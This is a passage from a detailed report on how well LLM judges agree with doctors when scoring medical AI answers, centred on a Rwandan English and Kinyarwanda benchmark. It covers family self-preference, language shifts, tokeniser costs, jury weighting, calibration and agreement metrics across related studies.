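Gemini's ratio of 1.66 is smaller than the doctors' but may matter more, because a health service will often use AI judges to choose between models. In the earlier worked example, the clinician gives a 5 in 60% of cases and averages 4.39. A ratio of 1.66 would add about 0.19 points to that average, and GPT-5's ratio of 1.23 would add about 0.08. In the benchmark, only 0.03 points separated Gemini-2 from GPT-4o on the English questions. Gemini as the judge could easily rank Gemini-2 first, and GPT-5 as the judge could rank GPT-4o first, without either ranking reflecting the quality of the advice. The actual increase with Gemini as the judge is probably smaller than 0.19 points, because Gemini already gives so many fives.

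Other studies have found the same kind of preference, though not in every model. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated it after controlling for answer quality. The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high, two weaker Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B scored its own too low, much as MedGemma did with its family's answers in the Rwandan study. Claude and GPT judges also tended to favour answers from other models in their family, so the lack of a figure for Claude in the Rwandan study is no reason to trust Claude to judge another Claude model's answers. *Who Judges the Judge?*, by Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues, tested judges including Gemini 2.5 Pro and MedGemma on French medical questions and found that their judgments depended on the source of the answer.

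Judges may favor answers from their own model family partly because the wording is familiar. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text, and Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave the pieces of a related model's answer about twice the probability they gave to text from another family. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated family preference by 61%, though they don't claim that familiarity causes the preference. If judges do respond to familiar wording, removing the author's name from the prompt won't help, because the wording is still there. It is safer to use a judge from a developer that made none of the models being compared.

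### From English to Kinyarwanda

Williams and colleagues fitted their statistical model separately to the English and Kinyarwanda scores. For each language, they calculated the absolute difference between each judge's expected score and the doctors'. The table shows the difference in Kinyarwanda minus the difference in English, so a positive number means the judge was further from the doctors in Kinyarwanda.

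| Judge | Change in distance, in points (95% credible interval) | Direction in Kinyarwanda |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | +0.24 (0.16 to 0.33) | More lenient |
| GPT-5 | +0.12 (0.08 to 0.17) | Harsher |
| Gemini | +0.10 (−0.05 to 0.26) | More lenient |
| Claude | +0.05 (0.01 to 0.08) | Harsher |
| GPT-OSS | −0.13 (−0.21 to −0.06) | Harsher |

The upper limit for GPT-OSS appears in the paper without a clear minus sign. A limit of −0.06 fits best because it makes the interval roughly symmetrical around its middle value of −0.13, as the other intervals are around theirs.

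Only MedGemma's scores changed by more than 0.20 points, the study's margin for equivalence. A judge that matched the doctors exactly in English and then changed by as much as MedGemma did would fail the equivalence test in Kinyarwanda. Gemini's scores may not have changed at all. Combining judges into juries made the changes smaller.

The judges' existing tendencies mostly became stronger in Kinyarwanda. GPT-5, already harsh, became harsher, while Gemini and MedGemma, already lenient overall, became more lenient. GPT-OSS was somewhat lenient in English, so becoming harsher brought its average score closer to the doctors'. This doesn't show that GPT-OSS understood Kinyarwanda better than English, because a judge that understood the language poorly and took off points at random could have moved in the same direction.

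Measuring only the distance between a judge's scores and the doctors' can also hide a shift between languages. A judge that scored 0.2 points above the doctors in English and 0.2 below them in Kinyarwanda would be equally far from them in both, although its scores had fallen by 0.4 relative to theirs.

The larger problem is that the doctors scored different questions in the two languages. The researchers chose the questions at random, so the two sets are unlikely to differ greatly, but the answers also differed. The models wrote separate answers in each language, Meditron's Kinyarwanda answers were missing, and the other models' answers scored slightly lower in Kinyarwanda. If a judge gives nearly every answer a 5, its scores will be further from the doctors' when the answers are worse, even if it reads both languages equally well.

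The human answers allow a cleaner test because each exists in both languages with the same content. Researchers could have a judge score both versions and see whether the language alone changes the score. They would need new work from doctors only to decide which score was better.

Other research suggests that language itself does affect scores. *LLM Evaluators are Biased across Languages* (Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that language still predicted a judge's scores after controlling for the judge's uncertainty, and that the difficulty of the content didn't explain the difference either. It also found that models tend to give higher scores when they are less confident. That fits MedGemma and Gemini, which became more lenient in a language that was probably rare in their training data, but not the three judges that became harsher.

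Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, studied languages from the family that includes Finnish and Estonian, whose words change form a great deal, as Kinyarwanda's do. They concluded that a judge can't be relied on to carry over to such languages without adjustment, at least for qualities that depend on a whole passage, and they recommend checking it against human scores in each language. Researchers often skip this check. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of work in many languages, reports that most studies use a single judge and that researchers tend to trust it too much. A Rwandan service would have to redo any correction based on English scores using Kinyarwanda scores, especially with MedGemma.

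### Why Kinyarwanda costs more

Before a language model reads text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. Developers charge by the token. The tokeniser's vocabulary comes from a large sample of text, most of it in English and a few other languages. Frequent English words therefore get a token each, while words from a language that rarely appears in the sample are split into several.

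Kinyarwanda has a further disadvantage because it is agglutinative, meaning that it builds long words from many small parts. For example, the single word *ndagukunda* means "I love you". Each verb can take so many forms that most are too rare to have their own token.

*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) measured the effect on translations of the same sentences. GPT-5's tokeniser used 1.22 tokens per word in English and 2.29 in Kinyarwanda, 1.88 times as many. That ratio probably overstates how many extra tokens Kinyarwanda needs to say the same thing, because a language that can express a sentence in one word needs fewer words. If a Kinyarwanda translation had 20% fewer words than the English, it would use about 1.5 times as many tokens. Somide warns that counting words works poorly for languages like Kinyarwanda and also reports tokens per character and per byte.

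The difference was smaller for the answers in the Rwandan benchmark. Rutunda and colleagues counted an average of 905 tokens for an English answer and 1,173 for a Kinyarwanda one, 30% more, although the two had similar numbers of words. The average answer cost 0.35 US cents in English and 0.44 in Kinyarwanda.

Judging became 3.6% to 11.2% more expensive, depending on the judge. With Claude, the most expensive judge, the average cost of an evaluation rose from 11.8 to 12.2 cents. The increase was small, probably because most of a judge's work doesn't depend on the language of the answer. The rubric and the four examples were the same for every answer, and the judge's reply was mainly a list of 11 numbers. A health service can ignore the price difference when it chooses a language for its evaluations, but the loss of accuracy is a better reason to hesitate.

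The tokeniser can't explain the differences between judges. Somide notes that GPT-OSS splits text in the same way as GPT-5, so both judges received the Kinyarwanda answers in identical pieces. Yet one moved away from the doctors' scores and the other moved closer to them.

### A Japanese version of HealthBench

The Rwandan study compared languages within one country. When a test is moved to another country, its scoring criteria may assume the wrong health system. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *JHealthBench-L*, using 79 patient consultations from OpenAI's HealthBench. HealthBench has a separate list of criteria for each conversation, and an AI judge marks each criterion as met or not.

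The researchers made two Japanese versions. One was a plain machine translation. For the other, GPT-5.5 proposed changes to suit Japanese medicine, and physicians accepted, corrected or rejected them. The final version had 1,022 criteria.

One case, about acute chest pain, came from Brazil. Under the translated criteria, an answer earns credit for giving Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of the 54 answers from 18 models gave them. Under the localised criteria, an answer earns credit for giving 119, the Japanese ambulance number, and 48 of the 54 did. The same answer from Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.51 out of 1 under the translated criteria and 0.84 under the localised ones.

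Across all cases, the average score rose by only 0.027, and the models' ranking changed little. But when the researchers graded identical answers to the conversations that were the same in both versions, the verdict changed on 17.7% of the criteria with altered wording. Some of that is noise, since verdicts also changed on 7.3% of the unaltered criteria when the judge graded them again. Verdicts changed on 25.5% of the criteria that the researchers had adapted specifically to Japan. Some of the other edits corrected mistakes in the original test, such as a criterion that deducted points for correct first aid.

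The judge Hisada and colleagues chose, Qwen3.8-27B, was not the main problem, since it agreed with the physicians' final verdicts better than individual physicians agreed with one another (kappa 0.70 against 0.51). The physicians had helped to refine the criteria they were marking, so this wasn't a fully independent check. Still, the judge could apply the criteria it was given, though it couldn't make up for errors in them, such as a wrong ambulance number.

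Rwanda's rubric has the opposite weakness, since it contains no facts specific to any country. Adding Rwandan facts to the criteria, as the Japanese physicians did with Japanese ones, needn't take long. The Japanese team allowed an hour of physicians' time per case. Specialists adopted GPT-5.5's proposal for 81% of the criteria and rewrote 4% from scratch, although they missed a few errors in proposals that looked suited to Japan, such as one naming an institution that doesn't offer the service in question.

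Claude's average score changed by only 0.05 points in Kinyarwanda, but its scores for individual answers may have changed much more. That happened in the Japanese results, where the average barely moved while many individual verdicts changed, because answers gained points on some criteria and lost them on others.

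## Combining several judges

An LLM jury combines several judges' scores into one, usually by a weighted average. This is meant to balance lenient judges such as Gemini against harsh ones such as GPT-5. Williams and colleagues built three juries from their five judges. The best jury was equivalent to the doctors on 5 of 11 criteria, one more than Claude alone. No jury was equivalent to the doctors on demographic bias.

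### When averaging helps

A judge's error includes a consistent harshness or leniency and a part that varies from answer to answer. Averaging several judges' scores can reduce both, but only if the judges make different errors.

Averaging judges' scores cancels steady errors that go in opposite directions. In the earlier worked example, the clinician's expected score was 4.39, GPT-5's was 3.82 and Gemini's was 4.86. The two judges' average is 4.34, which is 0.05 below the clinician's score, although each judge alone misses by about half a point. If both judges had been half a point too lenient, their average would also be half a point too high.

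The varying errors shrink as a jury grows, if the judges make them independently. The French mathematician Condorcet proved a version of this for majority votes in 1785. If every voter is right more often than wrong and votes independently, a larger group is more likely to reach the right verdict.

Language models don't vote independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

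effective number = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation)

The nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, calculated as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), where 0.39 is the correlation between models. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. Kohli estimates that a majority vote of nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On two similar tests, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

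Newer and more accurate models don't solve this problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. But a majority vote of the three leading models was right more often (93.3%) than that of a mixed panel of 11 (91.5%), because the small models were much less accurate. The mixed panel did better on a second test, about safety, where the leading models had a smaller advantage.

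A jury may still be useful when nobody knows which judge is best. Kohli points out that earlier researchers who reported gains from juries had compared them with the average single judge. A health service that hasn't checked its judges against doctors might have picked a poor one, and a jury limits that risk.

### The three Rwandan juries

Williams and colleagues combined the judges' expected scores rather than their scores for individual answers. Each judge contributed one number per criterion, already averaged over the answers. This averaging removed most of the variation between answers before any jury was formed, so the juries could only offset the judges' consistent errors.

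In one jury, all five judges had equal weight. For the other two, the researchers searched for the weights that brought the jury's scores closest to the doctors' expected scores across the 11 criteria. The weights could not be negative and had to sum to 1. One search minimised the sum of squared differences between the two sets of scores, and the other the sum of absolute differences.

Minimising absolute error and minimising squared error can favour different juries. Suppose one set of weights gives scores that differ from the doctors' by 0.50 points on one criterion and 0.10 on four others, while a second set gives scores that differ by 0.22 on all five. The absolute errors sum to 0.90 for the first set and 1.10 for the second, so minimising absolute error favours the first. The squared errors sum to 0.29 and 0.24, so minimising squared error favours the second. If scores within 0.20 points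 count as a match, the first set could match the doctors on four criteria and the second on none, so minimising absolute error suits a test that counts matches.

| Jury | Published weights | Criteria on which it was equivalent to the doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.20 for each judge | 1 of 11 |
| Least squared error | Gemini 0.65, GPT-5 0.16 | 4 of 11 |
| Least absolute error | Claude 0.45, Gemini 0.38, MedGemma 0.16 | 5 of 11 |

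The equal-weight jury matched the doctors on fewer criteria than its five members did on average (two each). This can happen even though a jury's error is never larger than the average size of its members' errors. For example, if two judges match the doctors exactly on a criterion and three are 0.50 points too lenient, the jury is 0.30 points too lenient, which is too far off to count as a match.

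Gemini has the second-largest weight in the best jury, although it matched the doctors on only one criterion by itself. It helps because it tends to score too high on the criteria where Claude scores too low. If Claude is 0.30 points too low, Gemini is 0.30 too high, and MedGemma is exactly right, the jury is only 0.02 too low. GPT-5, the harshest judge, has no weight in this jury.

The weights of the best jury sum to 0.99 because of rounding. Those of the squared-error jury sum to 0.81, although the method requires 1 and Williams and colleagues describe the remaining weights as effectively zero. The printed weights can't be the ones they used. In the worked example, the printed weights would give the jury an expected score of 3.77, which is 0.62 below the clinician's, and a jury scoring that low would hardly match the doctors on four criteria. A weight of 0.35 for GPT-5 would correct the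 sum, but confirming it would require refitting the weights to the public scores.

### Errors that no weights can remove

A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest scores being averaged. If five judges give expected scores of 4.97, 4.98, 4.99, 5.00 and 5.00, any weighted jury of them will score between 4.97 and 5.00. This is roughly what happened with demographic bias, where the doctors probably averaged 4.8 or lower. Searching for better weights couldn't help because there was no stricter judge to give more weight to.

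The best jury is also too lenient on inclusion of irrelevant content, because it averages three judges that are each too lenient on that criterion. GPT-5 was the only judge that wasn't, and it isn't in the jury. The jury's five matches therefore come from the other nine criteria.

### Whether the fifth match would last

The gain from four matches to five is weak evidence that a jury is better than Claude. The researchers chose the jury's weights to fit the doctors' expected scores on 11 criteria, then counted matches against those same scores. The search could have given Claude a weight of 1 and the other judges 0, so the chosen jury's total absolute error could not be larger than Claude's, even if its advantage came from peculiarities of these answers and these six doctors.

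A fairer test would fit the weights on half of the questions and count the matches on the other half. Researchers could also fit them on ten criteria and test the jury on the eleventh, which would show whether the weights work for a quality they weren't fitted to. The public scores would allow both tests. Because the advantage is only one extra match, I expect it would shrink or disappear in some of the splits.

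### Steadier scores in Kinyarwanda

Using juries reduced the effect of switching from English to Kinyarwanda. The equal-weight jury's distance from the doctors barely changed (−0.005 points). The distance grew by 0.02 points for the squared-error jury and by 0.06 for the absolute-error jury, and both increases could be due to chance. For MedGemma alone, it had grown by 0.24 points.

The equal-weight jury was steadier than its members because some of them became harsher in Kinyarwanda and others more lenient, and these shifts offset each other. But the jury's scores still differed from the doctors' scores, with only one match. The best jury was no steadier than Claude, whose distance from the doctors' scores grew by 0.05 points.

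### A calibrated jury in South Africa

Rouillard and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about juries, using two of the same judges. Their jury added OpenAI's o3 to Claude and Gemini and took the plain average of their scores. Since all three scored too low, averaging couldn't remove the error. The jury's scores were 0.89 points too low for the diagnosis itself and 1.27 points too low for the list of alternatives.

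Rouillard and colleagues used isotonic regression, a kind of calibration, to remove this offset. It picks the adjustment with the smallest squared error among all those that never reverse the order of a judge's scores. Suppose the specialists average 2.0 on the diagnoses that a judge scored 1, 3.1 on its 2s, 2.9 on its 3s, 4.2 on its 4s and 4.6 on its 5s. The averages for the 2s and 3s are in the wrong order, so the method merges the two groups. If there are 40 diagnoses with a 2 and 60 with a 3, all 100 get their joint average of 2.98. The 1s, 4s and 5s become 2.0, 4.2 and 4.6.

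The researchers fitted a separate curve for each judge and each of the four qualities, then averaged the three calibrated scores. They tested the curves by repeatedly fitting them on four fifths of the diagnoses and checking them on the remaining fifth. The Rwandan jury weights were not tested on held-out data.

After calibration, the jury matched or outperformed the second panels of specialists on the 30 diagnoses both had scored. It also ranked eight diagnosing models in nearly the same order as the original panels. Rouillard and colleagues conclude that a calibrated jury is a reliable stand-in for expert panels in this kind of evaluation.

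Most of the improvement came from calibration, and little came from combining the three judges. For the diagnosis score, calibration reduced the judges' typical errors from between 1.3 and 1.5 points to about 1.05, and averaging the three reduced that only to 1.00. By the formula for the effective number of judges, the three were equivalent to about 1.1 independent judges. That figure is probably a little too low, because any error in the specialists' scores is included in the measured errors of all three judges.

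The jury did no better than its best member at catching dangerous diagnoses. For diagnoses the specialists considered risky, Rouillard and colleagues measured how often a judge's safety score was at least three points above the specialists'. The rate was 4.2% for the jury, 3.2% for o3, 5.3% for Claude and 7.4% for Gemini. At least one judge made this error on eight diagnoses, and at least two did on five of those. The second panels of specialists had a rate of 16.7%, but they scored very few risky diagnoses.

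Calibrating the Rwandan judges would probably let a jury pass the equivalence test on all 11 criteria, even demographic bias, because calibration moves each average to the doctors' average. A calibrated jury therefore needs a test on individual answers, such as the one in South Africa.

### When more judges don't add validity

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested a jury on individual answers and found little benefit. Afrasyab took 50 health conversations from HealthBench and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A safe reply would ask for the missing details or acknowledge uncertainty. Four models replied to each conversation and then judged whether each reply handled the gap appropriately. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is also a physician, labelled 50 of the 200 replies without knowing which model had written them.

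The table compares several ways of combining the four verdicts with the labels of the stricter independent clinician.

| Who must approve the reply | Kappa with the stricter clinician | Replies approved that the clinician rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 0.26 | 17 |
| Grok 4.3 alone | 0.55 | 9 |
| At least two of the four judges | 0.30 | 16 |
| At least three of the four judges | 0.39 | 12 |
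| All four judges | 0.56 | 8 |

Requiring approval from two of the four judges was hardly better than using GPT-5.5 alone, and requiring it from all four was about as good as using Grok alone. All four judges were more lenient than this clinician, so pooling their votes did not remove their leniency. Requiring unanimity partly offsets this because any one judge can reject a reply, but the clinician still approved only 74% of the replies that all four judges approved.

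With only 50 replies, the margins of error are wide. Grok's kappa could plausibly be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.77, so the ranking of the rules may change in a larger sample. The judges also looked more lenient when compared with the stricter clinician, who approved 52% of the replies, than with the other, who approved 70%.

The jury made comparisons between models more stable. Its ranking of the four models stayed the same whichever judge Afrasyab left out. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, its own replies rose from third place to second.

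### Letting the judges deliberate

Williams and colleagues plan to let AI judges discuss their scores, as the Rwandan doctors did. Unlike a weighted average, deliberation could in principle produce a final score lower than nearly all of the original ones, if one judge points out a problem and the others lower their scores in response.

Early results from other researchers are discouraging. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) had models score summaries of patients' records and compared the scores with those of seven physicians. OpenAI's o3-mini alone reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818. The best group discussion, in which o3-mini played a high scorer, a low scorer and a coordinator, reached 0.768. The margins of error overlap, so discussion may not have made the scores worse, but it cost more without visible gain.

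One example shows how a discussion can fail. The physicians gave a summary's organisation a median score of 3, and o3-mini alone also gave it a 3 because one event was out of place. In the group, both scorers gave it a 5, and the coordinator accepted that score because they agreed. All three roles used the same model, so they were unlikely to bring different knowledge to the discussion.

Mixing models doesn't necessarily help. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a judge compare two general chatbot answers and then debate its verdict with a critic. To test for a preference for length, they padded one answer and checked whether the verdict stayed the same. On one set of questions, the verdict stayed the same in 74% of cases before any debate and in 61% to 66% after one round, depending on which model was the critic. Further rounds barely changed this. Some of the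 drop may be random, since a debate can change a verdict for reasons unrelated to length, but the judge clearly didn't become more dependable.

Ma and colleagues had better results when several judges worked separately and another model read their verdicts before writing its own. This design would be sensible to try on the Rwandan answers because it keeps one judge's early opinion from swaying the rest. It would still need at least one judge to notice the demographic bias, and virtually none did with the original prompt.

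## Why other studies found AI judges closer to doctors

Williams and colleagues describe their results as bleaker than those of other studies. In several other medical studies, AI judges agreed with doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with one another, but the best AI judge in the Rwandan study matched the doctors on only 4 of 11 criteria. Part of the gap comes from how researchers calculate agreement, but a larger part probably comes from the information the judges were given. Most of the successful judges could check an answer against a specific list, a patient's notes or approved guidance, while those in the Rwandan study had a general rubric and four examples.

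### Four favourable results

The best-known result favourable to AI judges comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of 5,000 health conversations, each with its own criteria. Physicians wrote the criteria and gave each one between −10 and 10 points. An answer might earn 7 points for explaining that antibiotics don't work against viruses, or lose 8 for advising a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then checks whether the answer meets each criterion.

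In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used this grader to assess the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. They also repeated OpenAI's check of the grader on 3,000 examples that physicians had graded. GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.707 against the physicians, compared with 0.681 for the physicians against one another.

Macro-F1 measures how well a judge recognises both met and unmet criteria, even if one kind is much rarer. The judge gets an F1 score for each kind, and macro-F1 is the average of the two:

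F1 = 2 × correct verdicts ÷ (2 × correct verdicts + false alarms + misses)

Suppose a physician decides an answer meets 80 criteria and fails 20. An AI judge agrees on 70 of the 80 and 11 of the 20. Its F1 is 140 ÷ 159, or 0.88, for met criteria and 22 ÷ 41, or 0.54, for unmet ones. Its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.71, about the same as GPT-4.1's. A judge that marked every criterion as met would agree with the physician 80% of the time but have a macro-F1 of 0.44.

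A macro-F1 of 0.71 is therefore less impressive than it seems. The judge in this example misses 9 of the 20 failures, and its kappa is 0.42. GPT-4.1 did well compared with physicians who often disagreed with one another.

Williams and colleagues write that GPT-4.1 achieved human equivalence on all 34 criteria in the HealthBench study. A single macro-F1 can't support that claim, because a judge can beat the physicians on average and still do worse on many criteria. The questions that Agnoli and colleagues graded had more than 41,000 criteria in total, so the 34 must be criteria that recur across conversations. A check limited to them would provide little evidence about criteria written for a single case.

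The MedHELM test used a jury of three models. According to *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), 20 clinicians scored 56 answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity. The jury's intraclass correlation with the clinicians was 0.47, compared with 0.43 between clinicians.

With so few answers, the jury's lead could easily be due to chance. The preprint by Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.69 for the jury. The jury did better than the clinicians on answers to patients' questions (0.63 against 0.52) but worse on clinical notes (0.31 against 0.46). BERTScore, a simple program that measures how similar an answer is to a reference text, scored 0.44 overall and 0.67 on patients' questions, where it beat the jury.

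Croxford and colleagues reported a much higher figure, 0.818, for o3-mini. They held back 40 summaries for the test and compared the median score from seven doctors with the median from seven runs of the judge. Replacing any one of the doctors with the judge did not significantly change the group's agreement. The judge tended to give the same score as the doctors or one point higher.

The most useful result for a health service comes from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, tested a judge on 1,285 exchanges between surgical patients and the clinic's AI assistant. The judge classified each exchange by whether the question was within the assistant's scope and whether the assistant had handled it correctly, giving four possible verdicts. Two physicians had already classified every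 exchange separately and then settled their disagreements. The judge's verdicts matched theirs in 93.1% of cases (kappa 0.852).

This result concerns individual answers to real patients. The judge flagged as wrong 322 of the 357 responses that the physicians considered wrong and 50 of the 928 they considered correct. The judge and the assistant both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they could have shared some gaps in knowledge, but the judge was slightly stricter than the physicians overall.

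These studies differ from the Rwandan one, and from each other, in several ways at once:

| Study | Criteria | Possible verdicts | What the main result compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | 11 general ones | 1 to 5 | The judge's and the doctors' average scores on each criterion |
| HealthBench | Mostly written for each conversation | Met or not met | Individual verdicts |
| MedHELM | 3 general ones | 1 to 5 | Scores adjusted for each rater's strictness |
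| Croxford and colleagues | 9 general ones | 1 to 5, except for one yes-or-no item | Median scores from seven doctors and seven runs |
| Collaco and colleagues | Decision rules for one service | Four categories | Individual verdicts |

### Criteria written for each case

Williams and colleagues consider the design of the rubric a likely reason for the gap with HealthBench. The earlier example of the 52-year-old woman at the genocide commemoration shows how much difference it can make. The Rwandan rubric asks whether an answer omits any critical information and wants a score from 1 to 5. A doctor could replace that question with a list for this patient:

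| Does the answer… | Clinician's answer | Gemini-2's answer |
|---|---|---|
| describe a way to calm her now? | No | Yes |
| advise against pressing her about the genocide? | No | Yes |
| mention her low weight as a concern? | No | Yes |
| name a person or service to refer her to? | Yes | Yes |

To score omissions with the general criterion, a judge has to know that 38 kilograms is worryingly light for an adult and decide how much that matters in this case. With the list, a doctor has already decided this, and the judge only has to check whether the answer mentions her weight. The criteria now supply much of the medical and local knowledge that the judge would otherwise need.

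Researchers could do the same for demographic bias. In the earlier example of the 16-year-old who asks about contraception, one item could be whether the answer tells her to come back with a parent. A judge that gives every answer a 5 for fairness might still get that item right.

But a list covers only what its writer thought of. Gemini-2 would lose no points on any of the four items for its remarks on the Gacaca courts, and an unexpected form of bias would also go unnoticed. Someone has to write a list for every question, so lists work better for a fixed test than for a live service that receives new questions every day.

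The best evidence that specific criteria bring AI judges closer to doctors involves GPT-OSS, which matched the Rwandan doctors on none of the 11 criteria. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, used the larger version of GPT-OSS to grade Chinese answers about laboratory reports. Physicians had written separate criteria for each case, and the judge marked each one as met or not met. On 1,296 verdicts, the judge's macro-F1 was 0.930 against the majority verdict of three physicians. The physicians averaged 0.904 when Zhao and colleagues compared each with the other two.

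All the answers in that check came from one model, and the measure differs from the Rwandan one. Still, the contrast probably doesn't arise because GPT-OSS is generally unable to judge medical text. The judge did worst, at 0.848, on whether an answer applied the evidence correctly to the patient, which was also where the physicians agreed least.

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* reports a similar result for clinical summaries. A jury of ten models checked whether each summary contained particular facts. The jury's kappa with the majority vote of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician.

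Croxford and colleagues also warn against calling a quality "implausible" in a rubric if a score of 5 means that the text is plausible. Five of the Rwandan criteria have names of this kind, including potential for demographic bias. But that name can't explain why the judges missed the bias, because a judge that misread it would give fair answers a 1, and the judges gave them a 5.

### Yes-or-no verdicts

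When there are only two possible verdicts, a judge has fewer ways to disagree with a doctor, but it can still be too harsh or too lenient. In the earlier worked example, the clinician gives 85% of answers a 4 or a 5. If those scores count as a pass, the judges' odds ratios give pass rates of 65% with GPT-5 as the judge, 83% with Claude and 97% with Gemini. The harsh and lenient judges therefore still disagree about whether the service is good enough.

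*Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Diekmann and colleagues that comes close to separating the effect of the number of possible verdicts from that of the type of criteria. Three experts labelled 1,080 answers to patients' questions on eight general qualities, most of them similar to those in the Rwandan study, each with only two or three levels. Five open-weight AI judges then did the same. Their average accuracy was 0.976 for agreement with scientific consensus, but 0.682 for missing content and 0.700 for the extent of harm.

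A simpler scale with only two possible scores didn't make the judges dependable on the qualities that need the most clinical judgement. They scored 0.966 on bias, but that figure means little because the labels were very unevenly distributed. Specific criteria seem to matter more than a simpler scale.

### How the measure changes the result

MedHELM's figure leaves out the errors that made GPT-5 and Gemini fail in Rwanda. Bedi and colleagues standardised the scores by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. Like tau-b, the resulting figure shows how well a judge tells better answers from worse ones, but not whether it is harsh or lenient.

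MedHELM and Croxford and colleagues also use a version of the intraclass correlation that describes the reliability of several raters' average. It is higher than the agreement between single raters:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the agreement between single raters and k is the number of raters. With two raters, the average kappa of 0.22 between a model and a clinician in Rwanda would rise to 0.36.

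Croxford and colleagues raised agreement further by using the median of seven doctors, because one doctor's oversights have little effect on it. The formula can estimate the effect of a similar panel in Rwanda. Two clinicians there had an average kappa of 0.32, so the average of seven such clinicians would have a reliability of 0.77. A judge's agreement with that average would be about 0.22 × √(0.77 ÷ 0.32), or 0.34. Applying the formula again, with the judge and the panel as the two raters, gives 0.51.

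So the Rwandan study's 0.22 could have been about 0.5 in a study that used this method, slightly above MedHELM's 0.47. This calculation is rough because it treats kappa as an ordinary correlation and the Rwandan clinicians had discussed their scores. But it shows that we can learn little by comparing the published figures directly.

The measure doesn't explain all of the difference from Croxford and colleagues, whose judge did agree better with doctors. Their 0.818 implies an agreement of 0.69 between the two medians, about twice the estimated 0.34 for Rwanda. They also report a similar Krippendorff's alpha, 0.677.

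Combining criteria can also raise agreement. Suppose doctors score four summaries 5, 5, 4 and 4 for readability and 3, 3, 2 and 2 for synthesis (how well they bring the information together). A judge gives the same summaries 5, 4, 5 and 4 for readability and 3, 2, 3 and 2 for synthesis. Kappa is 0 on each criterion, because the judge's scores are unrelated to which summaries the doctors scored higher. When all eight scores go into one calculation, kappa is 0.8, because the judge and the doctors both score readability higher than synthesis.

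Croxford and colleagues report agreement of 0.818, with a confidence interval of 0.772 to 0.854. That interval is about as wide as expected if they calculated agreement across roughly 360 scores, from 40 summaries rated on nine qualities each. Some of the 0.818 may therefore reflect differences between the qualities.

Results often vary a great deal between criteria. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* compares the scores that an AI judge, a senior ophthalmologist and a trainee gave 640 answers to questions about eyes. The judge agreed with the ophthalmologist more than the trainee did on accuracy (kappa 0.788 versus 0.664), but less on completeness (0.436 versus 0.572). An average would hide that a doctor was still the better choice for judging completeness.

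### Source material, language and the human standard

The judges in the study by Croxford and colleagues received both the patient's notes and the summary. They could check many statements by comparing the two texts, and could spot errors such as a missing operation or a wrong date. The Mayo Clinic's judge received approved guidance on the patient's procedure. The Rwandan judges had no such source to check answers against.

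Croxford and colleagues say that judging answers to medical questions needs its own validation. When they gave o3-mini a related task, assessing lists of patients' diagnoses, agreement fell from 0.818 to 0.710, although the judge received a reference answer this time. MedHELM's jury did better on patients' questions than on notes, but with only 25 and 31 answers, this is weak evidence that questions are easier to judge.

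Working in a language other than English can't explain much of the gap, because most of the Rwandan evaluations were in English. GPT-OSS also did well with Chinese answers in the study by Zhao and colleagues, and the best judges do well in German. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians and nine models marked answers to 3,800 exam-style questions as correct or incorrect. Gemini 3 Flash, the best judge, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' consensus, compared with 0.709 for the physicians with the consensus of their colleagues.

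Training text contains much more Chinese and German than Kinyarwanda, and much more about the health systems of China and Germany than about Rwanda's. An exam question also has the same answer in a city hospital and a village. Rwanda could be a harder setting for a judge because the right advice there depends on what a health worker can do and what a family can afford. Criteria adapted to Rwanda, like the Japanese ones in JHealthBench-L, could give a judge that knowledge.

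The studies also use different standards for a judge. HealthBench and MedHELM measure whether it agrees with a doctor as well as another doctor would, which is an easy test when doctors disagree a lot, as they did in both cases. The Rwandan study used an equivalence test that even a second panel of doctors might fail.

The AI judges in the Rwandan study would have failed the easier test too, because they agreed with the doctors less than the doctors agreed with one another. But the doctors' discussions probably made that test harder to pass.

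### A German audit with results closer to Rwanda's

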